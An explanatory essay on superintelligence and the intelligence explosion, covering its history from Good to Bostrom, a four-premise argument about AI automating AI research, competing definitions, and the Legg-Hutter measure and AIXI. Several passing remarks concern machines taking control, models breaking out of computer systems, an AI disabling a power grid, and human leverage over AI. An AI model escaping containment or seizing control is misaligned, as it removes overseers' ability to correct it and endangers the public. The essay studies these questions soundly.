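# Superintelligence and the Intelligence Explosion: Definitions, the Gap with Humans, and the Argument from AI That Builds AI

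## The idea of machines that design better machines

Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost all domains. A chess engine that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess. An intelligence explosion is one way superintelligence might arrive quickly. AI systems would take over AI research and build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, until years of progress fit into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers. More recently, senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside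 the companies that build them. The paper urges governments to prepare for an explosion but calls the evidence preliminary.

### How an AI system is made

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a basic procedure in which the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, to improve its performance.

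The first major stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model's developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and trains it to predict each fragment from the ones before it. Predicting text well requires grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, so the network learns some of each. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a broken program, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once, which no company can do with its best engineer. Running the model for longer also helps, and many recent gains came from letting systems write out intermediate steps before they answer.

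All of this uses compute, the computing power for training AI systems, running them, and conducting research experiments. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one elementary calculation. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert report. A run can take three months or more, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

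AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The developer can use the gain to build a stronger model or, if the method also reduces the compute needed to run models, to run twice as many copies of an equally good one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the second option by treating the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. A company can therefore enlarge its AI workforce by improving its software, even if it never adds chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, builds on this idea. It uses "software intelligence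 explosion" to mean one driven by better software alone, with the hardware held constant. This is the version to take most seriously in the near term, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips have to be manufactured first.

### What AI researchers do

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. A researcher who suspects that a change to the training recipe will help tries it on a small model, compares the result with an unchanged one, then judges whether the gain will hold on a model that costs thousands of times more to train. Anthropic uses a small version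 of this loop as a test, in which the task is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

According to Anthropic, rather little of AI research is inspiration. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, come years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic sells coding agents and so has an interest in describing research as mostly labour, which is a reason to discount its account somewhat. But even Anthropic says that AI is not yet good at judging which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Researchers call this research taste, and much of the dispute about automation is over whether it is one more skill for AI to learn or something harder.

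### A program that rewrites itself, and a company that builds the next model

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The phrase suggests a single program that repeatedly improves its own source code, and computer scientists have worked on such programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Working systems test their changes instead. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed such systems and found that most stop improving quickly. In one method, Self-Refine, a language model criticises and revises its own output, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without an outside check on what is correct, models often make their answers worse. Zhang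 and colleagues suspect that sustained self-improvement requires a system to hold an adequate description of its own workings, which they do not find in current models.

AI companies use AI to improve AI differently from how self-editing programs improve themselves. A company's current model writes code, runs experiments and prepares data, and a training run then produces a new set of weights. The current model can do this work without understanding its own weights, just as an engineer can work without understanding her own neurons. The company also tests whether the new model is better, an outside check that self-editing programs tend to lack, though the check is only as good as the tests. The early plateau of self-editing programs is therefore weak evidence about what happens when AI systems do the work of a research laboratory.

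Ord applies the term to both loops, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and adds that nobody has reached that point. The broad usage is more convenient because AI takes over the work gradually, and the endpoint already has its own name. It is called full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every task in AI research and development without human labour. This is a different milestone from human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, which performs about as well as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. A typical person cannot do AI research, and a system that can might still be bad at many things that typical people can do.

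### From von Neumann to Bostrom

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann puzzled over why machines build only things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants more complex than they are. He supposed that below a critical size each automaton produces something less complex than itself, while above it, in words that Zhang and colleagues quote, the process "can become explosive". He never managed to define what he meant by complexity.

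In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, Alan Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not describe machines designing better machines.

That step came from Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime code-breaker. He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design them better than people and could produce successors superior to itself. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably"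 be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations sometimes omit.

Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Even if a design takes a week, the factory to build it may take three years. Good also assumed that the explosion starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual task. The present-day argument starts earlier, with systems that can do AI research, even if they can't do everything else.

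Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its most famous name, "the Singularity." His first printed piece on it appeared in Omni magazine in January 1983, according to his bibliography. Ten years later he told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) counted AI as one of several routes to it, along with computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. He added that smarter entities would create still smarter ones on a still shorter time scale. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already modeled a runaway of this kind with equations in 1985. Good had forecast, in a passage Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the twentieth century ended, but none did.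 Good was more accurate about the machine's construction, expecting it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought progress at a human pace was wildly unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a long exchange that the two later published as a book, the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate. Hanson thought earlier episodes in which one kind of growth led to more growth were a fair guide, and that Yudkowsky had to show why this one would differ. The partial loop inside AI companies, where AI helps people build better AI, has so far neither stalled nor run away. This fits Hanson's view better, though Yudkowsky was writing about a loop with no people left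 in it. Yudkowsky later put the disagreement in a more tractable form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves when it puts its gains back into improving itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the discussion together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, judged it markedly more rigorous and comprehensive than earlier work on the subject.

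### The argument in four premises

Good's "unquestionably" covers several separate claims. Spelled out for AI systems that do AI research, the argument has four premises.

1. AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.
2. The progress that this labour buys outweighs diminishing returns. Each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the greater difficulty of the next round uses up.
3. No other bottleneck stops the loop early, whether a shortage of compute or data, a task that resists automation, or a step that simply takes time.
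4. There is much room above the human level.

Chan and colleagues give the case for taking the first two together. Computers have long helped design computers, and progress has been steady rather than explosive. They argue that chip-design software helps engineers, who remain the scarce input, whereas an AI that does research replaces the scarce input, so each software advance speeds up a growing share of the work that leads to the next. They also list four frictions that work against this acceleration: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. The first bears on premise 2 and the others mainly on premise 3. None bears on premise 4, because a loop can accelerate for a while whether or not it eventually reaches a limit.

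If all four premises hold, AI progress speeds up once AI systems do the research, keeps speeding up, and takes capability far past the human level in a short time. Reaching superintelligence in the full sense requires one more assumption, that skill at AI research produces systems that are good at nearly everything else. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. Chan and colleagues are more guarded. AI agents can quickly test a change to AI software, but progress in biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback from the physical world, and AI could be superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

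Even if one of the premises fails, things can still change. If AI never acquires research taste, for example, premise 1 holds only in part. People would then direct the research while AI did the rest, and the human share of the work would set the pace. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the remaining tenth, research would go only ten times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has seen a mild case of it, with human review becoming the new bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code. In 1993, Vinge described a harsher version in which nobody could automate the design work and hardware improvement levelled off, leaving very powerful machines that never "wake up".

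If premise 2 fails, automation brings a burst of progress that fades as the remaining improvements get harder to find. If premise 3 fails, the loop runs only as fast as its slowest part, perhaps building chip factories and power lines, and an explosion would have to wait for those to speed up too. If premise 4 fails, AI improves very fast but stops not far above the best human researchers. This would still be an upheaval. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

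Premises 2 and 3 are also matters of degree. Diminishing returns may eventually slow the loop, but only after it has run long enough to matter. Similarly, it matters whether a shortage of compute would halt the loop after three doublings of efficiency or after thirty. Superintelligence also doesn't depend on the loop. If premise 4 is true, ordinary research directed by people could still produce it, though later and with more warning.

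## Superintelligence defined by comparison with people

Whether AI has reached superintelligence depends partly on how the term is defined. Nearly everyone who has defined it compares AI with people, but they disagree about which people AI must outperform and how thoroughly. An AI that did every task slightly better than the best living person would meet one leading definition but fall far short of another.

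### Four definitions

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. A machine that ran every laboratory on Earth would not qualify if one novelist still wrote novels as good as its own. The definition is less strict in another way, because it compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine far ahead of the best individual in every field would qualify even if a team of five hundred specialists could outperform it.

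Bostrom relaxed the condition on breadth to "virtually all domains of interest", so a system can fail to surpass people in a few domains and still qualify. He didn't specify how far a superintelligence must surpass people or who decides which domains are of interest. These omissions mattered little in 2014, when no system was close to meeting the definition.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, tried to make the comparison measurable. They grade AI systems on generality and performance. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They measure performance by percentile among adults who already have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of people fluent in English. Level 2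 begins at the median, Level 3 at the 90th percentile and Level 4 at the 99th. A Level 5 system "outperforms 100% of humans". If it is also general, it is an artificial superintelligence. Such a system might also do things that people can't, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

Percentiles can't show how far a system exceeds the best human. A system slightly better than the world's best translator and one far better than her both outperform 100% of humans. Level 5 therefore doesn't require a large margin, whereas Good's and Bostrom's definitions do. It is also imprecise about breadth. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected to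 treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the mapping from percentiles to levels underspecified, and notes that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework.

The most demanding of the four definitions also comes from Google DeepMind, and two of its authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, had worked on the levels. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical measure as its reference point, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. Its working definition is more practical and requires a superintelligence to exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The comparison is with the best that well-coordinated people recruited from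 the entire human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size.

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. The superintelligence must reliably outperform them in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year. They chose the group's size to resemble an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The definition assumes that the experts are coordinated, so the AI gets no credit for avoiding the meetings, turf wars and duplicated effort that slow down real organisations.

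Nobody could run this contest, and Genewein and colleagues offer it to give a rough sense of their definition, so it is more useful as a description of scale than as a test. Morris and colleagues would classify an AI at expert level in every field, but beyond the experts in none, as a Level 3 system. No human has ever been expert in everything, and Genewein and colleagues allow that such an AI would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, somewhere between human-level AI and their own threshold.

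Other writers also compare superintelligence with groups of people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines it as able to perform intellectual feats that no person or group of people can. The essay sets the minimum at a large, well-coordinated set of AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at a hundred times human speed. Groups seem a better comparison than individuals, since it took groups to build the jet engine and sequence the human genome. A machine that could outdo any individual but no research institute would be remarkable, but it would not be far ahead of humanity.

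### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, an installment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises three ways he distinguished in which a system could exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and can be improved by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but is not necessarily faster at the ones they can. The post illustrates the three with baking, where a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

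A fast mind can do much of what a collective can. If it runs a thousand times faster than a person's, it can take a job meant for a thousand people, do the parts one after another, and finish in the same time without having to explain anything to colleagues. A collective can't always match a fast mind, because many jobs can't be divided. The reading-group post gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one.

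Existing organisations have the same weakness. In the post's example, someone steals chewing gum from a shop, and the retail chain can react no faster than the employee standing there. The company may have designed its procedures much more cleverly than any individual could, but doing so took months or years.

Members of a group know different things and approach problems differently, an advantage that speed might not replace. According to the post, a single fast mind could compensate by varying its approach over time. This is only partly convincing. A fast mind has time to train as a chemist and then as a lawyer, but it has to keep both educations in one memory, and it brings the same blind spots to each.

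The line between one mind and many is blurry for AI systems. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that human committees have to communicate "via the slow medium of speech", while machines could communicate so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Genewein and colleagues take the same view and count millions of instances running in parallel as a single superintelligence. Good also suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large, though he thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer.

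Quality is harder to get from the other two, speed and numbers. Bostrom illustrated it with the difference between humans and other animals. A monkey with a thousand times longer to think would presumably still not prove a theorem, and neither would a thousand monkeys. If some ideas are as far beyond people as theorems are beyond monkeys, people won't reach them directly by thinking faster or adding more thinkers.

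Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so all three have the same indirect reach even though each is directly suited to different tasks. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, called this an odd conclusion. An ordinary person sped up a thousandfold could build a qualitatively better mind only if ordinary human thinking, given long enough, is sufficient to build one. That assumption is close to what the argument for an intelligence explosion is meant to establish. If it is true, it also applies to humanity, which is a collective of billions with centuries to work on the problem. Humanity would then have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence and differ only in how long it would take, so indirect reach can't be used to define superintelligence.

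*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. It argues that a truly general AI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence, so such an AI is already a superintelligence, and a fast takeoff follows "from definitions". This is partly a matter of wording, because the paper uses "AGI" for something much broader than human ability. But the argument also overlooks the resources needed. If a human-level system needs an entire data centre to think at human speed, its owner can't run it a thousand times faster or start a thousand copies without far more compute or far better software. How long it takes to get either is an empirical question that definitions can't settle.

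### Hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly when one applies them to particular systems, some real and some imaginary.

| Case | Good | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No: superhuman, but narrow | No |
| A large corporation | No: not a machine | No | No: not an AI | No: about the size of the opponent |
| A million copies of an average person | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
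| One average person thinking 1,000 times faster | Probably not | Yes: the speed form | Unclear | No |
| Superhuman at mathematics, poor at errands | No | Depends how one counts domains | Depends how one counts tasks | Probably not |

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But AlphaFold, like a chess engine, is not a superintelligence under any definition, because it does only one thing.

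A large corporation can design an airliner, which no individual can. Morris and colleagues would nonetheless rate it at Level 0, where they put Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that distributes small tasks to human workers. Suppose a company replaces its whole staff with AI systems that do the same work equally well. The new company still outclasses any individual at designing airliners, but it writes sonnets only as well as its best poet and converses only as well as its best talker, so it fails Good's definition. It also fails Bostrom's, because he required a collective superintelligence to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system, and the new company only matches the old one, which was such a system.

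The million copies and the fast thinker can be compared by how much working time each provides. In one year, a million average people do a million years of work, five times the 200,000 years that 20,000 experts do in a decade. One person thinking a thousand times faster does a thousand years of work, 1/200 of the experts' total. The fast thinker therefore fails the threshold of Genewein and colleagues on working time alone. The million copies have more than enough time but lack expertise, and combining people who can't follow a proof doesn't enable them to follow it.

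If the copies are digital, expertise is less of an obstacle. One copy could spend ten years becoming a good chemist, and its owner could then duplicate it ten thousand times. Whether such a collective would be superintelligent depends on how capable an average mind can become with unlimited training, which nobody knows. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI systems as one of four possible pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, so they evidently think this route is possible but not guaranteed.

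Bostrom would count the fast thinker as superintelligent because speed is one of his forms of superintelligence. For Good and for Morris and colleagues, the answer depends on whether doing a task sooner counts as doing it better. In a timed examination, she would beat everyone. If she had a year to write the best symphony of the century, she would have a thousand years of thinking time for revisions, but it is unclear whether an average composer could use that time to surpass Mozart.

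A system that is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at errands is an exaggerated version of today's AI. AI systems have constructed a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They have also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Genewein and colleagues cite both results. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions and found a similar uneven pattern in all of them. Language, memory for facts and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, choosing means to an end and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest, and these are roughly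 the abilities that errands require. Two Gemini 3 models scored best. They are no longer Google's newest, so the level of ability has probably risen since, but the unevenness could remain.

Good's definition excludes a system that excels at mathematics but can't run errands. The other definitions permit some exceptions, so whether they exclude it depends on how errands are counted. Errands could be a permitted exception if they are a single domain like physics, law or music, but someone could also count booking a trip, moving house, planning a wedding and organising a conference as separate domains, which would mean many more exceptions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to add abilities together. Morris and colleagues give two criteria that can conflict. They would grant a level to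 a system that passes most of a benchmark, but they also write that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to deny it one.

A reasonable way to settle such a case is to look at why the system fails. If it can't run errands because it lacks a body, the failure is irrelevant to intelligence, and Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks for much the same reason. But if it fails because it loses track of a plan after twenty steps, it will also do badly as a manager, a general or a laboratory head, so it doesn't meet the "virtually all domains" standard however the domains are counted.

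### A baseline that moves

Human performance changes over time, although all of these verdicts assume it is fixed. A programmer with an AI coding agent can do in an afternoon what took her a month in 2010. *The Relativity of AGI* points out that human populations also differ in education, culture and access to tools. The phrase "human level" doesn't specify what resources the people have. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may vary by task. For instance, they would rather judge a self-driving car's safety against a driver with modern assistance systems than against one without them, because the assisted driver is the realistic alternative.

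Comparing an AI with people who may use any AI they like doesn't work as a definition of superintelligence. People could use the system being tested and always match it by copying its answers. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which humans reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. Banning all tools doesn't work either. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers without pencil and paper, so a pocket calculator would count as superhuman at arithmetic.

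Their threshold specifies experts from 2010 to prevent this. Those experts have computers, search engines and a modern scientific literature but no useful AI assistants, and ten years is too short for them to build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem. Any date before modern AI would work about as well. With a fixed baseline, a system can't stop counting as superintelligent because people bought better software, but the label no longer compares the system with people living at the time. A system could far surpass the experts of 2010 and still be only modestly ahead of a research institute in 2035 that uses slightly older AI for everything.

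Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as together with a large group of humans. Modern chess engines may already pass this test within chess, since a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes its play worse. A team can always ignore the machine and do the work itself, so a machine that gains nothing from the team must be at least as good as the team alone. In practice the bar is probably much higher than that, and Genewein and colleagues expect it to be higher than the one set by their own definition. People who become skilled at directing AI may keep adding a little to systems that already far outperform any human organisation, and those systems would not qualify.

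They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it sets the bar too high and partly because it wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, they would still be needed to use the system for things that people find worthwhile. The first reason is more persuasive. Under this definition, the height of the bar would depend on how good people are at working with AI, so better training for managers could postpone the arrival of superintelligence without any change in the machines. Whether people can add anything to the system's thinking is still worth asking as a separate question, because it bears on whether human researchers will remain useful in the loop of AI building AI.

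Some researchers would drop the human comparison. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a bundle of specialised abilities that evolution happened to produce, not a natural reference point. The paper proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, whether or not people can do them. This measure may well be more useful to engineers, but it doesn't show whether people could still check an AI's work, compete with it or restrain it. Answering those questions requires comparing the AI with people, however imperfect the comparison is.

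### When fewer than all domains are enough

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that an AI does not have to match or exceed every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous. It "just needs to surpass enough of them" (Pachocki, 2026). An AI could therefore become very useful or very dangerous without meeting any definition that requires it to surpass people in "all" or "virtually all" areas. Pachocki gives the example of computer security, where models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of systems. An agent that can get into all but the most secure infrastructure can affect much of the world without a body. *Human ≠ AGI* had made a narrower claim in 2020, that superiority in a few strategic domains is enough to make an AI dangerous.

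Pachocki also writes that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to judge objectively, which is a reason to expect lopsided systems. Developers' priorities add to the unevenness. He says OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automated AI research and to work on alignment, which means making AI systems try to do the right thing by human standards.

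If he is right, meeting an all-domains definition is a poor warning sign. An AI might disable a country's power grid, or take over most of the work of designing its successor, while it still writes dull novels and navigates poorly. An intelligence explosion also doesn't need an AI with broad abilities to start. Someone who waits for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense before worrying or celebrating could be years late.

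"Enough" can't replace "virtually all" unless someone specifies what the abilities must be enough for. A system may have the abilities needed to hack a bank years before it has those needed to run a drug trial. Pachocki's remark also leaves out a difference that the broad definitions capture. An AI that lacks an important ability still needs people for some work, which gives them some leverage over it. A system that far exceeds people in virtually every domain has no such gap, and this is a good reason to keep a separate word for it.

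It may be hard to tell when that point has come. Pachocki says that the intelligence these methods produce is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that as AI surpasses people in more ways, it becomes harder to understand exactly how capable it is.

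## Whether intelligence lies on one scale

The phrase "far more intelligent than humans" suggests a scale on which people are at one point and a machine could be much higher. Percentiles among humans can't provide such a scale, because they stop at 100. The most developed candidate is the Legg-Hutter score, which is defined without reference to humans. Its critics doubt that any single number could measure intelligence. If they are right, "far more intelligent" has to be defined without a scale.

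### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then made the idea mathematical. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment might pay only for winning. The agent's score is

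Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
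- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and Υ is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the comparison across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these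 weights.

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, each a game with two buttons, A and B. The prize is 1/2 in the first round and halves every round after that.

- In the steady game, pressing A wins the prize.
- In the alternation game, pressing a different button from last time wins the prize.
- In the slide game, A means resting at the bottom of a playground slide, which earns a sixteenth of the prize. B means climbing, which earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down whatever it presses and wins the whole prize.

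Legg and Hutter use versions of the last two games. One agent, the Repeater, always presses A. Another, the Alternator, presses B, A, B, A and so on. If the shortest descriptions of the games are 3, 4 and 6 bits long, the agents' scores are as follows.

| Game | Weight | Repeater's reward | Alternator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1/8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Alternation | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
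| Weighted total | | 0.126 | 0.078 |

The Repeater wins overall despite losing two games out of three, because the steady game is the simplest and counts most.

With infinitely many environments, fixed habits like these do badly, and an agent does better if it learns. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random near the bottom. A simple learner that records which action has brought the best rewards does better. One that also remembers its last two moves does better still, since it can discover the alternation game, and one that plans two steps ahead can discover the slide. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores below even the simple learner because it can only play chess.

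Legg and Hutter didn't know what a human would score, but they suggested that the score might not be very high compared with those of some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs. Their measure is hard to use as a test because nobody can calculate K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a version that one could run in practice. Genewein and colleagues took the score as their reference point for superintelligence but don't use it literally.

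### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The three games also show what the best possible agent would do. Suppose an agent knows the rules of all three games but not which one it is playing. It can press A and identify the game from the reward: 1/2 means the steady game, 1/32 means the slide, and nothing means alternation. It can then play perfectly. This agent, the Learner, earns 1 in the steady game, 1/2 in alternation and about 0.20 on the slide, for a score of 0.159. No agent can score higher with these weights.

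Hutter's AIXI does the same with every computable environment at once. It starts with the weights 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> as probabilities and updates them after each observation. It then calculates the expected future reward of every course of action and chooses the one with the highest. It needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because an experiment likely to increase later reward already has a high expected reward.

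No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require checking every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Even if the value of K were known for every environment, calculating all the possible futures would take an infeasible amount of computation.

AIXI's score is nevertheless an upper bound by definition. The bound applies to the weighted average, so other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments. The Alternator earns 1/3 on the slide and the Learner only 0.20, because the Learner spends a round finding out where it is. Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that Google's self-driving software would do better because it starts with knowledge of our world. Genewein and colleagues point out that a fair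 comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival. Even then, a specialised system might win on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would eventually score higher as the tests became broader.

Computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with an agent that follows a table of AIXI's moves until little reward remains and ignores the rest. The proof shows that such agents exist but not how to build one, because filling in the table would require AIXI's answers. Genewein and colleagues describe known algorithms that approach AIXI as they get more compute, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. These results don't establish how close physics allows a real machine to come. We also can't use AIXI to tell how much of the scale lies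 above people, because nobody knows where people are on it.

### The choice of machine and the choice of tasks

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose that on a different reference machine, the shortest program takes 5 bits for the steady game, 3 for alternation and 4 for the slide. The Repeater's score falls to 0.035 and the Alternator's rises to 0.094, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

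The standard defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed amount. But even a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the choice of machine could alter rankings, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

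Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score. They imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule, but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, an agent that follows the rule scores close to the maximum. The rule can be anything computable, including "do nothing". Similarly, an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

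Their machines are contrived, and they themselves call them unnatural. The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to identify them as the machines that others can imitate most easily, but failed because the calculation has no stable answer. The objection therefore shows that the score is not an exact, objective number. It is a weaker objection to comparisons that have the same result on every machine anyone would seriously propose. For example, the Learner is still ahead on the second machine, with 0.106.

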